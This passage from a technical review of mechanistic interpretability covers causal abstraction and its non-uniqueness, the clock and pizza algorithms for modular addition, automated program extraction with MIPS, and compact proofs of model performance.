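Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The mapping $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task presents two pairs of symbols, and the answer is yes if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm computes $B_1$, which is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and $B_2$, defined the same way for the second pair. It answers yes if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

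They also give a small hand-built network that performs the task for symbols coded as 0 or 1. Its first layer has four ReLU neurons, which compute $x_1-x_2$, $x_2-x_1$, $x_3-x_4$ and $x_4-x_3$ and replace negative results with zero. If a pair matches, both of its neurons are 0, and if it differs, one of them is 1. With $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the sums of the two neurons in each pair, the rest of the network computes

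$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1-d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1+d_2)\big)$$

which is 0 for yes and 0.01 for no. The mapping sets $B_1$ to 1 when the first two neurons are equal, and $B_2$ to 1 when the other two are equal.

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input but gives some of its neurons the activations they had on another. On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second differs, so $d_1$ is 0, $d_2$ is 1, and the output is 0.01, or no. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair differs, and the first two neurons have activations 1 and 0. If these two activations are copied into a run on the first input, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 1, the expression inside the ReLU is −1.98, and the output is 0, or yes. The algorithm also changes its answer to yes, because replacing its $B_1$ of 1 with the 0 from the second input makes $B_1$ and $B_2$ equal.

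There are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to choose the two inputs, and the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. When the two agree on only some choices, researchers report the share, called interchange intervention accuracy. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the pairs task and could not match the algorithm to any grouping of its neurons. They succeeded after rotating a layer's activations, which means describing them by new directions instead of by individual neurons.

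### Several explanations of one network

In *Everything, everywhere, all at once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and three colleagues tested whether circuit explanations are unique. They trained networks on toy tasks, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations, according to Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026). Many algorithms could also match the same network, according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025).

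Explanations can differ only in how they label the same computation. In the hand-built network, someone could read the first two neurons as recording either "same" or "different", choose separately for the other two, and adjust the final step to match. All four resulting algorithms pass every interchange test. The difference between explanations is more substantial when two separate groups of neurons can each produce a behaviour.

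Yavuz looked for such groups in three language models with one to two billion parameters. Each question took two steps to answer, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, such as which country the tower is in. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("France") to the right one ("Paris"), while replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the model's preference. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, but Yavuz chose the cutoff for confidence after seeing some of the results.

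This non-uniqueness is a problem for any claim that a particular dozen neurons are *the* circuit. It matters less for compactness, because the two groups may be redundant parts of one mechanism, and a fuller account can list both. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions behind such claims, including that the chosen components account for every causal pathway. It cites a well-known study of a language model that did not state whether its circuit met this assumption.

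Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual tests while having little to do with the content of a question. A smaller model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The right answer's lead depended partly on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular country.

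### Matching almost any algorithm to almost any network

Causal abstraction also depends heavily on which mappings it allows. Geiger and colleagues give a second circuit for the pairs task, with two internal variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four symbols. The output copies $D_2$, so $D_1$ does not affect it. This circuit never combines two separate comparisons, but a mapping can make it look as if it does. Let $B_1$ be $D_1$, and let $B_2$ be 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. For the input 0, 0, 1, 0, this gives $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, as the algorithm requires. To change $B_1$ to 0 and leave $B_2$ alone, the mapping must set $D_1$ to 0 and $D_2$ to 1. The output then becomes yes, as in the algorithm, but only because the mapping computes the new answer and puts it into $D_2$.

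Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, each layer must have activations that lead to each possible output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps. Roughly, the activations then always identify the input, so a sufficiently elaborate mapping can compute the algorithm's answer and select activations that produce it.

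The proof covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on networks that don't. One set of experiments used the pairs task, with each symbol coded as four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate after training. They tried linear mappings and non-linear ones, each a small neural network trained to produce a match. With linear mappings, the match between the network and the two-comparison algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With non-linear mappings, it was nearly perfect in every layer. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex mappings reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%.

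The second set used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is Juana, and the algorithm finds it from the order in which the names appear. With non-linear mappings, this algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. It also matched, though less closely, the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping matched it almost perfectly at every stage. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once that model was fully trained.

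One algorithm, which copies the first symbol of the pairs task and computes the answer from it, stayed near 50% accuracy under every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the mappings being too small. Geiger and colleagues write that even multilayer neural networks could not learn a mapping that worked, but Sutter and colleagues found working mappings for the other two algorithms on the pairs task and for the one on names.

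### Ways to choose between explanations

The most common response is to allow only linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues see some justification for this, because the next part of a network can easily use information that is available through a linear mapping. For the largest language model, linear mappings gave a good match only after training, which is also what one would hope for. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn the intuition for linear mappings into a formal argument. A linear test may also miss information that some small networks store non-linearly, though Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

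Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some of them combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. With a more flexible mapping, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Another approach is to make assumptions about the system instead of the mapping. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) gives a proof that an existing algorithm can identify a valid causal abstraction if the system has low-rank structure, which roughly means that a few hidden factors carry most of the influence between its parts. The proof is useful for a large network only if the network has this structure.

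A mapping that has memorised its examples should fail on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues' mappings did well on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used only names absent from the mapping's training data. An algorithm based on the order of names should work with any names, so this is good evidence that those mappings did not reveal that algorithm in the network. Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this kind of test. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some mapping produces a match, but they argue that the match is a good explanation only if it also helps predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, a child who solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by using the general algorithm should also manage when arrows replace the faces.

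Testing a mapping on new inputs doesn't settle every case. The mapping for the circuit with $D_1$ and $D_2$ works for all 16 possible inputs, so no further input of that kind can make it fail. Comparing description lengths works better here, provided that they include the mapping. The direct description of that circuit needs no recoding of its variables, while the two-comparison algorithm needs one, which adds to its length. The mapping also adds length in larger networks. A rotation of 16 neurons takes 120 numbers to specify, and a mapping that is itself a multilayer neural network can take far more. If the algorithm and mapping together are longer than the weights, they have not compressed the network.

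Counting length also allows for explanations that are nearly right. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that causal abstraction can't grade partial explanations because it is all or nothing. Suppose a network follows the pairs algorithm except that it treats one pair of different symbols as a match. An exact account must build that exception into the algorithm, while a two-part description can give the simple algorithm and list the exception as a correction. But researchers still have to decide how much complexity in the mapping to accept for a given gain in accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that earlier researchers faced the same problem with probes, small models trained to read information from a network's activations. One proposal was to use description length, but the field never settled on an answer. A later section covers tests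 that score whole explanations by their length.

### What non-uniqueness means for a compact account

If several short explanations predict a network's behaviour equally well, then the network has a compact account in more than one version. Non-uniqueness is therefore no argument against compactness. Classical mechanics can start from forces or from energies, and nobody concludes from this that the motion of the planets has no short description. The choice between explanations becomes important when they disagree about something, such as the effect of an ablation or the answer to an unusual input, and then an experiment can often decide between them. (Whether separately trained networks learn different algorithms for the same task is another matter, which comes up in the next section.)

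Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect interchange intervention accuracy with a model that had learned nothing. This weakens the evidence that a short algorithm with a high score is a compact account of a network. In their result, most of the actual description was in the mapping between the network and the algorithm. A researcher who claims to have found a compact account should therefore report how long the mapping is and how well the same method scores on an untrained network.

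## Small networks whose algorithm was recovered as a formula

The best case for a compact account is a small network that adds numbers modulo 113, the clock arithmetic from the first section. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reduced its computation to a formula with five waves. But one step in the middle of the network stayed unexplained for nearly two years, and similar networks turned out to use a different method.

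### The network and its late jump

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A transformer turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Attention layers then move information between positions in the input by taking averages whose weighting depends on the symbols. Nanda and colleagues used one attention layer and one MLP layer, which processes each position separately. The input is two numbers and an equals sign, and each of these three symbols gets an embedding of 128 numbers. The attention layer has four heads, which compute their averages side by side, and the MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons. The network scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. It has about 226,000 weights.

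Nanda and colleagues trained the network for 40,000 passes over about 3,800 pairs, 30% of those possible. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. After about 1,400 passes, the network had memorised the training pairs but still did badly on the others. At around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

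The change inside the network was more gradual. Nanda and colleagues took versions of the network from different points in training and removed everything from their outputs except the waves that the finished network relies on. The error of these stripped-down versions began to fall well before the jump. The general method had therefore been growing alongside the memorised answers, and the jump came as the network shed those answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely in grokking.

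### Addition as rotation

The algorithm treats numbers as angles. On a clock with $p$ hours, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi a/p$, where $2\pi$ is a full turn. The network also uses clocks on which each step is $k$ times as large, where $k$ is the frequency. On these clocks, $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The network's embedding records this position by its coordinates, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$.

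To add two numbers, the network needs the coordinates of the combined angle. School trigonometry gives them:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then compares this angle with the angle of every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The left side reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$. Nothing has to subtract $p$ when the sum is too large, because an extra $p$ only adds $k$ full turns. The last step is also easy for a network, since $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each answer and can be stored as weights. The final score adds up several frequencies, each with its own strength $\alpha_k$:

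$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

A case with $p = 7$, $k = 1$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$ is small enough to work by hand. The number 3 sits at about 154.3 degrees, with coordinates −0.901 and 0.434, and 5 sits at about 257.1 degrees, with coordinates −0.223 and −0.975. The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62, and the second gives (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78. These are the coordinates of 51.4 degrees, the position of 1 on a seven-hour clock. The scores are:

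| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The right answer, 1, has a clear lead here, but 113 numbers sit much closer together on the circle. With any single frequency, the best wrong answers score $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.998, so small inaccuracies could put them ahead of the right answer. With frequency 14, these are the two answers eight places away from the right one. The same two answers score −0.99 with frequency 35, so a network that adds the two waves rules them out. When the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their main network (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) are added at equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the answers eight places away score about 1.4.

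A prime of 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies, so the network uses fewer than a tenth of them. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

### Evidence that the network uses the formula

A formula can give the right sums without describing how the network computes them, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the waves inside the network. The weights that turn the 512 neurons' activations into 113 scores form a table of 57,856 numbers. Sine and cosine waves at the five frequencies reproduce this table with a remainder less than 0.55% of its size. When the researchers combined the neurons' activations according to these weights, they got close matches to $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, as the algorithm requires.

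The network produces about 1.44 million scores, 113 for each pair of inputs. The formula accounts for 95% of their variation with five frequencies and five strengths. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's cut the error on unseen pairs to about a fifth of what it was, so most of what the formula leaves out appears to be noise that makes the network slightly worse. The formula therefore describes the network's answers better than its exact scores.

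Ablations supported the same conclusion. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the error considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues blocked the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five sines and five cosines, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

This evidence is much less likely to arise by chance than the matches with untrained networks in the previous section, because the mapping here consists of sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and most of it is fixed before anyone looks at the network.

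Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the layer of neurons produces the products of cosines that the identities require. A ReLU neuron only adds its inputs and cuts off negative results. Attention can multiply, because both the numbers it averages and the weights it gives them depend on the input, and they found that two of the four heads did some of this multiplication, each for one frequency. They also found that for 433 of the 512 neurons, products of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing these neurons' activations with the fitted products raised the error by only 3%.

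### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input. With ordinary attention, they found the method described above, which they call the clock. When they fixed the attention weights so that the network always averaged its two inputs equally, they found a method that involves no multiplication, which they call the pizza.

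Both methods place the numbers on circles. In the pizza method, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint is at (−0.56, −0.27), in the direction of 205.7 degrees. Doubling this angle and subtracting a full turn gives 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. The angle is doubled because midpoints on the same line can fall on opposite sides of the centre, and doubling makes opposite directions the same angle. Identifying the line requires only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

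The resulting score at one frequency is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Modulo 7, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have the answer 1. At frequency 1, that answer's score under the clock is 1 for all three pairs, while under the pizza it is 1, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively.

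Researchers can use this difference to tell the methods apart. Zhong and colleagues cut a fixed-attention network's embedding down to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. With one circle, the network gave the right answer for only 32.8% of pairs, because the method fails when the two numbers are near opposite sides of the circle. With three circles it reached 91.4%, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention got every answer right with three circles.

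Zhong and colleagues gradually turned attention up and found a fairly sharp switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched, and some networks appeared to mix the two. A researcher therefore can't deduce which algorithm a network has learned from the task and training data alone, and has to examine the network itself. Both algorithms are equally short, however.

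In the same experiments, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs had embeddings that met the test for clean circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. In some of the other networks, the embeddings lay along a line or a twisting three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for future work. Perfect accuracy on a task with a one-line rule therefore did not guarantee that anyone could recover a similarly short method from the network.

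### The middle layer as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues established that the neurons of a pizza network double the angle, but they did so by running the network on every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the explanation comes from the weights. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has a phase $\phi$, which sets where its wave peaks. Apart from the shrinking factor, a neuron with phase $\phi$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(w(a+b)/2 + \phi)]$. Its effect on answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(wc + 2\phi)$, so the phase on the output side is twice the phase on the input side. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their combined effect would be an integral with a simple value:

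$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right side is the score the network needs. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under the curve, one per neuron. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, 512 neurons covered four frequencies, and the approximation error was between 3% and 5%.

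The integral makes the description of the layer much shorter. The description can state the integral and say that the phases are spread around the circle, instead of giving every neuron's weights or listing what the layer does on every input. An exact description still needs each neuron's phase and the size of its contribution. Yip and colleagues also proved limits on the error without trying every input, but these limits were loose, at 48% to 70%. They attribute the looseness to not fully understanding how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

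Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starts. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, apart from a few neurons with no real wave. These 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total, counting each network's separately, and the error was below 10% for 295 of them. The integral therefore describes most of these networks well, but not all. All the networks had fixed attention and added modulo 59, so Yip and colleagues explained the middle layer of a close variant of the original network, not the original.

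They also found that the pizza formula was incomplete. The clock formula explained 98% of the variation in their main network's full scores, while the pizza formula explained 86%. The cause was a weaker second wave, at twice the main frequency, in most neurons. This wave adds to the right answer's score when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza formula is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles with this doubled frequency and concluded that they played no significant role in the final predictions. A more accurate account of these networks therefore needs an extra term, which is another short formula rather than a list of exceptions.

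### Attempts to unify the accounts

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 113 has no such factors, but a wave can still give a rough remainder. At frequency 14, a wave repeats about every 8.07 numbers, so a neuron at this frequency responds almost equally to 0, 8 and 16. Several frequencies give several rough remainders, and only the right answer fits all of them well. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

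They tested it on transformers and multilayer perceptrons with one to four layers, for many moduli. They could replace each first-layer neuron with a simple wave in each input and keep the network's accuracy. Deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b-c$. These results describe the neurons' activity, whereas Zhong and colleagues counted circles in the embeddings. A network without clean circles in its embeddings may therefore still use simple waves in its neurons.

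McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. Nine are enough for a modulus of 10,000, whose addition table has 100 million entries. On this task, a compact account therefore becomes smaller relative to the addition table as the modulus grows.

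The unified account is shorter partly because it omits detail. It covers both the clock and the pizza, so it can't be used to predict whether a network will be less certain about 2 + 6 than about 4 + 4. That detail is necessary for predicting the exact scores, though it may not be needed to understand how the network reaches its answers. McCracken and colleagues also can't explain why a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learns all of the roughly $n/2$ frequencies for a modulus $n$, but only a handful if it has another layer or trainable embeddings. Nor do they know how many neurons each frequency needs.

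More recent papers report the same waves in other settings. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how neurons with single frequencies combine into the whole algorithm in a plain two-layer network, and why training from random weights reliably produces them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the trigonometric identities in an image generator that receives the numbers as pictures. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a transformer first looks up the values assigned to variables and then passes them to an MLP layer that adds them. The last case is useful because it joins two mechanisms, and the account of the whole is still short. (Researchers have also studied networks trained on other group operations, such as combining permutations, where they disagreed about the algorithm. A later section returns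 to those.)

### Turning networks into programs

Recovering these formulas took experts a lot of manual work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues automated the process for recurrent networks in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). These networks read a list one item at a time and carry forward a hidden state, a set of numbers that serves as memory. The method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It rewrites the weights in a simpler but equivalent form, then checks whether the hidden states fall into clusters that stand for bits or whole numbers. If they do, it can make a table of how each state follows from the last, look for the shortest formula that fits the table, and print the result as a Python program.

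For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current sum digit and the carry bit. The resulting program used the ordinary method of adding column by column and carrying, and Michaud and colleagues formally proved that it works for binary numbers of any length. Another network had learned to add up the last five numbers it had read. Without the rewriting step, its program had five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and its rules were full of other odd constants. After rewriting, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

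MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Neither solved the remaining 19. The results for similar tasks show where MIPS stopped working:

| Type of task | Solved by MIPS | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
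| Running total modulo n | n = 3 | n = 4 to 8 |
| Whether the number of ones is odd | Last 2 bits, last 3 bits, all bits so far | Last 4 bits |
| Sum of the most recent numbers | Last 2 to last 7 | None |
| Running minimum, maximum or most common value | None | All five tasks |
| Motion of an object under Newton's laws | No force, gravity, spring | Magnetic field |

The rule for a running total modulo 8 is no longer than the rule modulo 3, so these failures don't mean that the task lacks a short program. Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. In some networks the hidden states were slightly too noisy, and a few wrong entries in the list spoiled the search for a formula. Other networks, including those that found the most common value, stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot convert into bits or whole numbers. The researchers report that many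 of the failures were narrow, but they had already discarded any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so 32 out of 62 is the success rate on small networks that always gave the right answer.

### Tasks that already had a short solution

Every task in this section had a short exact solution before anyone trained a network on it. Michaud and colleagues wrote their list of tasks by hand, partly with known algorithms in mind. Training on these tasks often produced a compact mechanism, which researchers could sometimes recover in full. Knowing the task helped them considerably. Mathematicians have long used Fourier transforms for arithmetic on a circle, so sines and cosines were an obvious thing to look for once researchers saw that the weights were periodic. A researcher who studies a network trained to play Go or continue a paragraph of text has no known solution to look for,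 and there may be no short one.

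## Tests of whether an explanation is shorter than the network

The formula for modular addition did well in ablation tests long before anyone could explain the network's middle layer. Such tests can show that an explanation is partly correct, but they don't measure how much of the network it leaves out or whether it is shorter than the network. Several groups have since proposed stricter tests that measure both.

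### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a network to prove that it is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy without an explanation, but this takes a huge amount of computation when there are many inputs. Running it on only half of them guarantees at most 50% accuracy. A good explanation should give a better guarantee for the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues therefore measure the proof's length, counted as the arithmetic operations needed to check it, and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

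Each proof combines a program that calculates the guarantee from the weights with a written argument that the result is valid for any weights. The program assumes the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, so a wrong explanation leads to a low guarantee but never a false one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a guarantee above zero generally requires an explanation of the mechanism, not only of the outputs.

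The test case was a transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these from different random starting weights, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The networks have one attention head and no MLP layer, and they all work in much the same way. Attention weights each number about 3.4 times as heavily as the integer just below it, so the largest number dominates the weighted average, and the network copies it to the output.

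There are 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes an average, so a network that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on mixtures of them. To cover the input 5, 20, 60, 31, for example, it is enough to check sequences made up of 60, 31 and at most one of the other two numbers. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. A hundred of them save even more work by relying on details of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. The averages over the 151 networks show what the savings cost:

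| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more details of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up two sources of error | About 2 million | 34.9% |
| A variant with very crude limits on the remaining error | About 2 million | 0.0003% |

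The explanation made the proof about four million times shorter while lowering the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowered the guarantee much more. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely, so the test favours faithful explanations.

Gross and colleagues also counted the free numbers that a full description of the network's behaviour would still need if the explanation were correct. Running the network on every input leaves about a billion, the second proof in the table about 16,000, and the shorter proofs between about 4,000 and 8,000. The network has only 8,320 weights. By this count, the explanation is a tiny fraction of the size of the full list of inputs and outputs, but at best about half the size of the weights. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is a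 compact account of what the network does, but a guarantee needs many details that sentence leaves out.

### Structureless noise

Those details include what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small differences between the explanation and the network that follow no known pattern. In practice, these errors mostly cancel out. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a total of 1. The gap widens when one weight matrix multiplies another, because the proof has to combine the worst-case errors of both. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

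In Daniel Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross compares the problem to picking random directions in a space with many dimensions. Almost all pairs will be nearly perpendicular, but confirming this means checking every pair. He says some of the noise in a circuit can't simply be removed, because it may come from another circuit doing useful work. His group is trying to reduce noise by training networks further, and he says he has met no fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks. But the networks that find the largest of four numbers have no MLP layers, and Gross says nonlinear steps seem to be the hardest to compress.

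### Rival explanations of networks that combine permutations

Compact proofs can also help to compare explanations. Two groups studied the same kind of network, with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and disagreed about its algorithm. The network combines permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects. For example, there are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and one shuffle followed by another has the same effect as some third shuffle. The network has to output the third shuffle when given the first two.

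*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes an extension of the clock method for modular addition that also covers combining card shuffles. A matrix can represent each shuffle, and multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. (On a clock, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them adds the angles.) On this account, the network looks up the matrices of its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. The account explained 95% to 98% of the variation in the scores of four networks that added modulo 113, but only 59% for one network trained on five-card shuffles.

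Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number that records whether a shuffle is even or odd. They concluded that the neurons detect cosets, which are sets of shuffles such as all those that move the card in slot 5 to slot 1. If the first shuffle moves the card in slot 5 to slot $i$, and the second moves the card in slot $j$ to slot 1, the combined shuffle moves the card from slot 5 to slot 1 exactly when $i = j$. In an example from the paper, a neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the first shuffle for $i$ from 1 to 5, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the second for $j$ from 1 to 5, so the sum is zero only when $i = j$. Because ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, the network needs another neuron with the signs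 reversed to distinguish a zero sum from a negative one. Neurons for all 25 pairs of slots are enough to identify any shuffle.

The evidence for cosets looked strong. Over 99% of the neurons in 228 networks showed the coset pattern to some degree, and removing those that didn't show it left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five-card shuffles. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which detects cancellation better, reduced the networks' error, as the coset account predicts but the matrix multiplication account doesn't. Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well.

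Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the network has learned a small set of points that the matrices permute. For one matrix representation of five-card shuffles, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, and a complete circuit covers all 25 pairs. This also explains why networks learn that representation more often than another with matrices of the same size, which needs at least ten points and therefore at least 100 neurons.

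Wu and colleagues then turned the explanation into a proof. A network that followed the explanation exactly would be so symmetrical that getting one input right would mean getting all 14,400 right. Their program builds such an ideal network from the real one, checks it on one input, and calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. For 45 of 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, this guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input. A proof based on cosets guaranteed an accuracy of only 0% for every network, and they could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations.

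A threefold reduction in work is small, but it should increase with the number of permutations, because the work grows with the square of that number instead of the cube. For roughly half the networks, the minimum accuracy that the new explanation guaranteed was close to 0%. In many of these networks, Wu and colleagues found specific departures from the explanation, such as missing pairs of points. Ordinary ablations and interventions had not exposed gaps of this kind. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not be using the coset method, the effects were in the same direction as before. But they don't treat a guarantee of 0% as strong evidence against an explanation, because a partly correct explanation can also give 0% if the proof based on it makes overly pessimistic assumptions.

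### Counting surprise instead of proving

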